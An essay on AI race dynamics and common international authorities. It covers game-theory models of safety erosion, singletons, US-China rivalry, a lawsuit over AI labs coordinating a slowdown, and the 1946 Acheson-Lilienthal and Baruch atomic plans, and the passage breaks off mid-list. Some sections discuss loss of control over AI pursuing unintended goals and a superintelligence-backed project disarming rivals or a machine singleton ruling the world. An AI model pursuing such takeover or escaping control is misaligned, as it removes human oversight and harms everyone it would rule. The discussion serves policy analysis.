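# Global authority over powerful technologies: reducing the dangers of a race without entrenching oppressive power

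## The choice between competition and a common authority

A common authority over a technology is a body whose decisions about it bind several states, or all of them. Governments negotiated over such a body for atomic energy in 1946, and the idea has returned in the 2020s with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters mostly worry about race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to trade safety for speed because each fears that another will finish first. Opponents mostly worry that an organisation strong enough to hold back great powers might rule badly, and that by then nobody might be strong enough to remove it.

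In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 bore them out. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes instead that the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of extinguishing all life, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they might well have gone ahead, fearing that Germany was working on a bomb and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk. A German team with the same fears about the Americans would have had the same reason to hurry, even though neither side wanted to destroy the world. A serious miscalculation is also plausible. In 1954 American scientists expected about 6 megatons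 from a hydrogen bomb test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

An authority that could forbid both states from running the test would solve the problem. Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once effective global governance exists. The authority prohibits the weapon and sends inspectors, or it keeps its own arsenal in case somebody cheats. But to make either state stop against its will, when that state believes its survival is at stake, the authority apparently has to be stronger than either of them. This premise is open to dispute, because rivals have sometimes restrained each other through treaties and fear of retaliation, with no authority above them. Much of the disagreement about common authorities is about how much that kind of restraint can achieve.

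### Three dangers

People arguing about this subject often conflate three dangers: a catastrophe caused by racing, oppression by an authority, and a well-meaning authority that nobody can correct.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers of an AI race. Two of them, a war between the racing powers and a loss of human control over the systems they build, would be catastrophes for everybody. The third is defeat by a rival, but how bad that would be depends on what the winner does next. A winner who dominates everyone else has become an authority, so the fear of losing to such a winner is largely a fear of oppression.

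A global authority would become oppressive only if its rulers used it for their own ends or imposed a creed on everyone else. Bostrom worries that a harmful ideology or a special interest could capture a world government that began with better purposes. The new rulers would inherit a surveillance system built to find hidden weapons laboratories, which they could also use to find dissidents.

Even well-meaning officials can make errors that no one can correct. Suppose a global authority's honest staff overestimate the danger of some line of medical research and ban it everywhere. Patients die for lack of treatments the research would have produced, and because the ban covers every country, no one can do the research and show that the officials were wrong. Bostrom writes that a global regime "might never allow experiments with alternatives" that would reveal a better way. Correctability is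 the ease with which people can find and reverse an authority's errors, or dissolve the authority itself. An authority is entrenched when those under it can no longer remove it, reform it or leave it without intolerable hardship, even if it is benign. Lock-in is the broader term for any situation in which some feature of the world, such as who rules, becomes nearly certain to persist for a very long time.

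The distinction matters because a safeguard against one danger can make another worse. Requiring unanimity to amend the charter makes it hard for a faction to seize the authority, but also hard to repair a mistake in the charter. Elections help against oppression but do less against an error that most voters share. An exit clause sets out when and how a party may leave a treaty or the treaty may end. Making exit easy makes the arrangement easier to correct, but it also gives every member a reason to prepare quietly for the race that would follow the treaty's end.

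### From shared information to world government

In debates about a common authority, one side often pictures a team of inspectors and the other a world state, so it helps to place the possibilities on a scale.

The weakest form of cooperation is exchanging information, which leaves all decisions to individual governments and so does not yet create a common authority. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that such talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practices and not become an arms-control negotiation.

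The next option is agreed limits with inspection. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up a whole class of missiles and let the other's inspectors check. Each state still decided for itself whether to remain in the treaty. Licensing goes further by forbidding an activity until its operator has shown that it is safe enough. In the United States, for example, nobody may run a commercial reactor without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An international licensing body would hold the same power over firms and laboratories in many countries.

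Under international ownership, the authority does the dangerous work itself instead of supervising others who do it. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. World government is the strongest form of common authority, a single body with the final say over all states and enough force that none of them can resist it. No world government has ever existed. The League of Nations and the United Nations are the nearest attempts, but neither ever commanded forces that a great power could not defy.

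An authority's power depends on its breadth as well as its strength. A body that owned all the world's weapons-grade uranium would be powerful in its field but would have no say over newspapers, schools or taxes. Bostrom's argument calls for a capacity to settle the few disputes that could devastate civilisation, and he says this capacity need not extend to making states cooperate on other matters. He concedes that a single dominant superpower could in theory serve this narrow purpose as well as an institution that everyone had joined. This will trouble anyone who fears concentrated power, because a superpower strong enough to impose safety on the world could impose other things too.

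For AI, the world stands near the bottom of the scale, and most observers expect it to stay there for some time. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) reports no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), Brandt and Segal surveyed 362 people on behalf of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Respondents rated how coherent AI governance would be in 2035 on a 100-point scale, whose upper end meant enforced common rules that all major countries follow. More than 80 per cent gave a score below 50, and the mean was 32. Over 70 per cent thought that a serious AI accident would push governance towards coherence. The sample is narrow, since 84 per cent of those who gave a location lived in North America. The survey also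 closed three months before the American and Chinese governments announced their dialogue.

### The singleton

The most general term for the upper end of the scale is "singleton", which Bostrom (2005) uses in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It can also control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

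A singleton could be a state, such as a world republic or a world dictatorship, but it could also be a machine powerful enough that nothing could thwart it. Bostrom's examples also include a moral code. Suppose the code tells its followers to favor other followers. Once enough people have adopted it and can tell who else has, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread until it is universal. If it is detailed enough, the whole world then acts in a coordinated way even though no one governs it.

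A singleton does not have to be a tyranny. It could contain many different people and groups pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and elected representatives could set its goals. A machine singleton might guarantee security in the background and otherwise go almost unnoticed. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, among which Bostrom lists dangerous arms races first.

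The drawback of a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. Bostrom lists what limits the damage when a single state fails today: competitors may overtake it or intervene, some of its people emigrate, ideas and inventions arrive from abroad, and the example of better-run countries encourages reformers. A bad singleton would have no outside world to limit the damage in these ways, though a good one might preserve a variety of societies within itself as a precaution.

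The definition of a singleton leaves open whether it can be corrected. Since a singleton can defeat every challenger, correction has to come through its own rules. A world republic that its voters could dissolve would be correctable in principle. A universal moral code might be less so, because it has no institution to hear complaints. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and he points to the long growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. Throughout that growth, however, there have always been several independent powers at the top.

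### Why nuclear weapons, and why AI

Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison because they were the first invention to make the dilemma concrete for governments. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. The usual justifications for the comparison are the scale of the possible harm, the mixture of civilian and military uses, and the strategic importance of both technologies. Nuclear history also includes examples of most degrees of authority, from scientists' warnings through treaties and inspections to a serious plan for international ownership. But the differences are large. An atomic bomb requires rare materials and is hard to hide, while AI is software with uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, and nothing has yet produced the kind of agreement about its dangers that followed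 Hiroshima. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it is worth learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. A harder problem is that there has been only one nuclear age, so it is hard to tell which of its outcomes were due to luck.

AI has revived the question because it may provoke a race whose winner might become a world government. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the first could lead to the second and then to world government without anyone having planned it. Whoever builds AGI must decide whose instructions it ultimately follows, and the obvious answer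 is the project's own board. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough to yield superintelligence within a short time, the board gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. It might automate most of the economy, raise an army quickly and disarm other powers without bloodshed. The board could then choose whether to share power. Forethought calls these abilities speculative. The argument depends on progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one project, and other states might block it by threatening war or by withholding parts needed to make chips. But if the argument is even possibly right, leaving AI to competition does not reliably avoid a global authority, and could produce one that nobody outside the winning project had agreed to.

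The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not have fixed meanings. Rendall and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at the level of the most competent humans, and they note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates have since moved earlier. "Superintelligence" also has a second meaning. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of their September agreement. The White House text refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue where the Chinese text has "AI", because President Trump prefers that name for the technology as a whole. The agreement therefore does not show that either government has begun negotiating over superintelligence in the stricter sense.

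How strong a common authority over AI would have to be depends heavily on verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Searching for forbidden software is almost hopeless on its own, so many proposals rely instead on monitoring compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Compute comes from specialised chips, and advanced chips are roughly comparable to uranium and plutonium because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. But Hatz notes that chips give off no radiation, so a hidden store would be harder for inspectors to detect, and that once someone releases a trained model, others can run it without repeating the training that inspectors were watching for.

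If chips stay scarce and countable, rival states might manage with agreed limits and inspectors, and keep their independence in everything else. Rendall and colleagues doubt this can last, because better algorithms will probably let developers reach superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary computers as well as a few large data centres, and the arms control agreement would need something much closer to general surveillance to keep working.

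## How a race makes a dangerous technology more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how far safety can erode when teams race to build the first powerful AI.

### The race model

Each team has some capability, c, at building AI. It also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

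A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the nearest follower by an amount D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − D. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth s − D to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Overtaking therefore pays when

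s − D > s(1 − e), or more simply s > D/e.

A leader that takes more precautions than D/e gives the follower a reason to undercut it. The most safety it can keep is s = min(1, D/e), and the chance of disaster is whatever remains. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, a follower that stays behind has a 40 per cent chance of seeing the leader succeed, which is worth 0.5 to it, so its expected value is 0.2. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, leaving a 20 per cent chance of a success worth 1. The expected value is again 0.2, so it has nothing to gain. The technology and the leader's head start are the same in all three rows, so the rise in the chance of disaster from zero to 80 per cent comes entirely from how the teams feel about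 each other's victory.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. When μ is close to 0, corner-cutting decides everything, and the teams take no precautions at all. For μ = 2 and enmity 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

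| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the danger grows because a larger field tends to have a smaller gap between the best two teams. More teams can be safer when each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, a race between five such teams is very slightly safer than a race between two.

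Knowledge of the teams' capabilities usually increases the danger too. If two teams discover they are almost level, both know that a small cut in precautions will decide the race. The paper's abstract presents this as a general rule, but in the full analysis public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low, although complete ignorance is always safest. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own.

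The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the directions of the effects are more believable than their sizes. The model's assumption that all teams agree about how much danger a given shortcut creates is also optimistic, because real developers disagree. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors decides for everyone if any one of them can go ahead alone. A larger field is more likely to include someone who is badly overconfident.

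### Fear of the winner as a cause of racing

Enmity in this model need not involve hatred. A government will put a low value on a rival's success if it expects the winner to rule over it. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

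Fear of concentrated power leads many people to oppose a common authority, but it also helps drive a race. A competitor that could convincingly promise to leave others free if it won would reduce the enmity and the danger. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects.

But an authority can also raise enmity if outsiders think it is partisan. Suppose several states pool their work in a joint body to develop AI safely. The merger increases their lead over the nearest outsider from 0.2 to 0.3, which on its own would make the race safer. But the outsider comes to believe that the body is a front for its most powerful member, and the outsider's enmity rises from 0.5 to 1. The level of safety the body can maintain falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 70 per cent. An authority that could stop the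 outsider would avoid this result, but it would face the danger until it became that strong.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

The teams in this model cannot agree to hold back. Whether real states would keep such an agreement depends on which of two games they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In an assurance game, each side would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too, and races only because it is unsure. Writers on AI also call the second game a trust dilemma, a stag hunt or a coordination game.

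Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) fit both games into one model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research institute RAND. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects precautions. The first to get AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, which is normally smaller. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

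Accelerating against a cautious rival improves a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and this improvement is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in an assurance game. To take some illustrative numbers, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be a quarter, so that the improvement is worth 2. One country's payoffs are then:

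| Its choice | c = 1, rival holds back | c = 1, rival accelerates | c = 3, rival holds back | c = 3, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerate | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

When the shared cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. When the cost is 3, a country does better by holding back if its rival also holds back. But if both are racing, neither has reason to stop alone, because its payoff would drop from 3 to 1.

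The payoffs also determine how much trust an assurance game requires. A country should hold back if the probability that its rival will too exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. In the example where c is 3, this threshold is two-thirds, which is a lot of confidence for a government to have in an adversary. If c were 20, a probability of 10 per cent would be enough.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats superintelligence as closer to the case in which a race is very dangerous. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, 2 for racing against a restrained rival and 0 for restraint against a racing one. (The printed table seems to swap the 2 and the 0.) On these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than one chance in nine that its rival will, so even very imperfect verification could be enough. But this depends on governments agreeing that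 a race would be that dangerous, and the same paper gives an example of how restraint fails without assurance. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if it stops, and regards a Chinese victory as no better than a loss of control. It therefore builds, but would stop if inspections cut the 20 per cent to 5.

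According to a forum essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game between racing states changes once disaster is likely enough that a state would rather leave the technology unbuilt. The chance must exceed 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, but only 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad. The essay notes that several heads of leading AI companies have publicly put the chance at 10 per cent or more, or at least said that it is not negligible.

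In the RAND model, a worse outcome for the loser of the race can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes no difference to the essay's threshold. This is because restraint means different things in the two models. In the essay, if both sides hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and nobody loses, whereas in the RAND model both countries can be careful and one still comes second. An agreement to go slowly therefore has to offer something to whoever finishes second. An agreement not to build at all avoids this problem while it holds, but it gives each side more to fear from a secret breach.

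The RAND result also depends on the assumption that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. If the second racer added more than 2 to the cost in the example above, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. They also assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards. A government that thinks disaster is unlikely may be in a prisoner's dilemma while its more worried rival is in an assurance game, and then assurances from the worried side would not be enough.

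A long wait for AGI can help countries cooperate. In another version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. They can agree to go slowly on the understanding that a single breach will lead both to race from then on. If AGI is probably far off, and mutual restraint earns more in the meantime than mutual racing, this threat can sustain the agreement. As AGI gets closer, the countries have less future cooperation to lose, and the threat weakens. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the forum essay quotes, expects arms control to be "extremely unstable" around superintelligence for a similar reason, since a few months' lead might then be decisive. However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over time,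 such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

Information about a rival can therefore make a race more or less dangerous. A leader has a reason to cut corners on safety if it learns that a rival is close behind, and a reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. Ideally, inspectors would reveal only whether a laboratory has complied, but it is hard to confirm that a laboratory has stopped without learning how far it had got.

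### War, defeat and loss of control

The models use a single number for everything that might go wrong. Rendall and colleagues explain separately how a race would contribute to each of their three dangers.

The simplest danger of starting a race is losing it, since at most one side can win and it may not be the side that started. A race also makes war more likely, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Governments can estimate how many missiles a rival has, but they may disagree widely about how capable its AI is, so two governments could enter a confrontation each believing that it would win. One of them might not know that the other had already broken into its computer systems. A race would also encourage armed forces to automate their decisions, which leaves less time to think in a crisis. And it would raise the stakes of the existing dispute between China and the United States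 over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

A government that expected its rival to achieve a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. However, Rendall and colleagues would be less confident of peace if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

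The third risk is losing control of AI that pursues goals its makers never intended. Alignment research aims to prevent this. A race leaves less time for that research, draws people and money away from it, and makes competitors more secretive about their findings. It also makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. But rivals share an interest in avoiding this risk even while they race, because no state gains if another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could similarly share a method of aligning AI without losing its lead.

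### The argument that a lead buys safety

Some people accept that a race adds danger and conclude that the responsible side should race harder. Aschenbrenner argued in a 2024 essay that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could give up part of its lead to work on alignment at the critical moment, and use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime.

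In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead makes disaster less likely. With enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent with a lead of 0.2 and 40 per cent with a lead of 0.6. But a follower in that model can respond only by neglecting its own precautions. A real follower can also steal the leader's work or attack its laboratories.

Katzke and Futerman grant the usual assumptions of those who advocate racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They reply that a rival would then see the American project as a threat to its survival. The rival could cheaply erase the American lead by stealing the finished model. If American security were good enough to prevent theft, the rival would have more reason to strike data centres and chip factories before the project finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional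 weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of such a war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might conceal how close it was, but a project this large would be visible from its construction sites, energy use and supply chain. Or China might not attack because it expected to win the race. In that case the race would be close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

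The two authors also argue that a decisive advantage would require a very rapid jump in capability, because rivals would have time to keep up or intervene if AI improved gradually. But a rapid jump would also give researchers the least time to find new methods of control as the old ones stopped working. A year's lead might then include only a few weeks with the systems that most needed testing.

These arguments are strongest against people who are certain that superintelligence would be decisive. A less certain rival might be worried enough to compete but not enough to risk nuclear war, and the doubts that Rendall and colleagues raise about preventive attack suggest that such a rival is quite plausible. A lead could then last for some time, but it would help only if the leader used that time to be careful. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has announced its intention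 to achieve "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for alignment. The same ambition that produced the lead may discourage the leader from using it for caution. The leader might also use the advantage to seize power.

### Whether the United States and China are racing

All these arguments would be much weaker if there were no race. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, says the story that China is sprinting towards superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

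Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of his co-authors, sets out the evidence. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. China's economic planners compare AI with the steam engine and electricity. The government has made no concerted attempt to centralise the country's compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. Chinese firms also spend much less than American ones. Zhipu AI, which wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

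American companies can benefit from talking about China. According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration on AI policy mentions China more than 30 times, in support of requests ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website which warned that the bill would let China take the lead. American policy has not always matched this language. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China.

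The same article contains some evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and in the Five-Year Plan it released in March 2026, China promises to "explore development paths" towards it. A threat can be real even if companies have an interest in exaggerating it. Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, although Katzke and Futerman's point about energy and construction suggests that a large one would be hard to hide. The evidence against a state-led Chinese sprint is fairly good, but it is weaker evidence that China would stay out of a race if its leaders changed their minds.

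A mistaken belief could also be enough to start a race. In an assurance game, a country that wrongly thinks its rival is racing will race, and the rival, seeing this, will have a good reason to follow. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling in this way. If he is right that the belief is mistaken at present, the easiest way to reduce the danger may be to correct it, which requires much less than a powerful authority. Transformer reports one small sign of the harm the belief does. The American AI plan of 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that this had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

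### Why companies cannot easily agree to slow down

Employees of American AI companies describe a race between their companies, so the doubts about a race between governments do not apply there. In July 2026, senior staff at several leading laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. If the companies are in an assurance game, in which each would slow down if it were confident that the others would too, the obvious remedy is a promise to slow down together. American antitrust law makes this hard because it restricts agreements between competitors not to compete.

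On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four firms in a federal court in California (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the public exchange was an unlawful agreement between rivals, and argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

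These are allegations, and four executives praising an idea in public is not the same as their companies signing a contract with dates and limits. But the suit shows a difficulty with such a contract. Making it more precise and binding would better reassure each company that the others were holding back, but would also make it look more like the kind of agreement the plaintiffs describe. Amodei foresaw this problem, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" them to talk.

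Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. In the race models, though, a leader that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. He shares the companies' stated fear of disaster but does not trust them to decide together how to prevent it. His suspicion is reasonable, since firms that agree to delay a dangerous product could use the same meetings to delay a cheaper one, and customers would struggle to tell the difference.

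A public regulator could impose one limit on all the American companies and answer to voters for it, but it could not bind their competitors in China. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) sets out the argument that Washington leaves the race between its companies unregulated largely because the US is in a race with China, and that neither race can therefore be controlled without an agreement between the two governments.

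## The 1946 plan to place atomic energy under one international authority

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up eventually and to hand its atomic industry to an international body that would own the dangerous plants and materials in every country. The offer, which failed within a year, is the main test case for a strong common authority.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea to 1944, before the bomb existed, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiations. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but he had mainly made the president suspect he was a security risk. By November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, had drafted a plan in stages. Countries would first share basic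 science and then admit inspectors. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed that the United Nations should set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the American government needed a detailed proposal to present to it.

### Why inspection alone seemed hopeless

A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants to draft the plan. The group was led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the bomb project, supplied much of the science, and the other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. After seven weeks the group set out its plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

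The consultants first considered the scheme most people had in mind, in which every country would promise not to make bombs, keep its own atomic industry and admit international inspectors. They concluded unanimously that this offered "no prospect of security".

One difficulty was that making reactor fuel and making bombs involve much the same steps until a late stage, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its operators meant to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that one plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as accounts and instruments. Someone would also have to track where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

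The consultants also doubted that the inspectors would be any good. An organisation that only policed other people's work would fall behind the science, and its staff could hardly search for a type of factory they had never heard of. The consultants thought able scientists would not want such dreary jobs, which might instead appeal to the kind of man who had joined the squads that enforced Prohibition.

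But the consultants gave the most weight to rivalry itself. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own. In an assurance game, inspectors are supposed to give each side enough confidence to hold back. The consultants believed no inspectorate could do this while rival states ran their own atomic industries.

### The Atomic Development Authority

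In the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a board of consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from states altogether. An Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own or lease all the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made material for bombs, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. The plan relied on the fact that a chain reaction needs uranium to begin, and on geologists' belief that rich deposits formed only under special conditions. The consultants admitted that their task would have been much harder if people could get atomic energy from clay.

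International ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anybody else's mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for, whereas a mine proves nothing if any country may mine for peaceful purposes. Inspectors would still have to find the mine and might miss some illicit work, but the consultants thought the whole effort from ore to bomb was too large to hide. Even without formal inspections, the Authority's staff would usually know what national laboratories were doing, because they would be prospecting for ore, designing reactors and advising those laboratories.

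Barnard and colleagues tried to keep the Authority's scope narrow, because they worried that too much centralisation "might make the price of security seem too high". States and firms could use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and, under licence, generate power. To inspect a suspicious site where it had no right of entry, the Authority might first have to convince a body such as the International Court that it had a case. Some organ of the UN, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority much as committees of Congress oversee American agencies. Barnard and colleagues left the details to whoever wrote the charter.

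The consultants kept this field narrow partly because they hoped the Authority could "denature" its fuel by adding another form of the same element, so that the fuel would still run a reactor but would not readily explode. About half of all atomic power could then stay in national hands. The consultants conceded that a country could remove the additive with enough effort. Doubts arose at once. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a State Department press release issued 12 days after the plan was published, General Leslie Groves had already called in leading scientists of the bomb project to discuss how much safety the method gave. Zaidi and Dafoe describe denaturing as a highly speculative idea that history has not borne out. Without it, many ordinary power reactors would have counted as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to own or closely supervise much of the electricity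 supply wherever atomic power became common.

### Seizure, and the balance of plants

Every plant would be on some country's territory, and the consultants did not expect the Authority to be able to defend it against that country's army. A UN guard would be little more than a token. The charter would therefore spread plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would have an unmistakable warning. The other powers would have similar plants within their own borders, so they could respond, alone or together, without first having to catch up.

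The seizure of an atomic plant might have given other countries about a year's warning before a bomb was built. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN, estimated in his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A country starting from nothing might need several years. Spreading the plants across countries would therefore have brought every host closer to a bomb, but it would also have made it unlikely that any one of them could be the only country to get one. If the arrangement had collapsed, the powers would have been racing again from a roughly level start.

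This arrangement also limited the Authority's power over its members. The Authority would have had a monopoly over one industry but no army, and any great power could have broken that monopoly by seizing the plants on its own land. The Authority would therefore have been strong but unable to entrench itself by force. It is less clear whether a member could have borne the consequences of breaking away, since the others would probably have started building bombs.

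### What Baruch changed

President Truman put Baruch in charge of the proposal largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. When he addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946, he kept their proposed Authority but changed other parts of their plan.

His main addition was punishment. The consultants had said little more than that other nations could take counter-measures against a violator. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for five offences:

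- possessing or using an atomic bomb
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb
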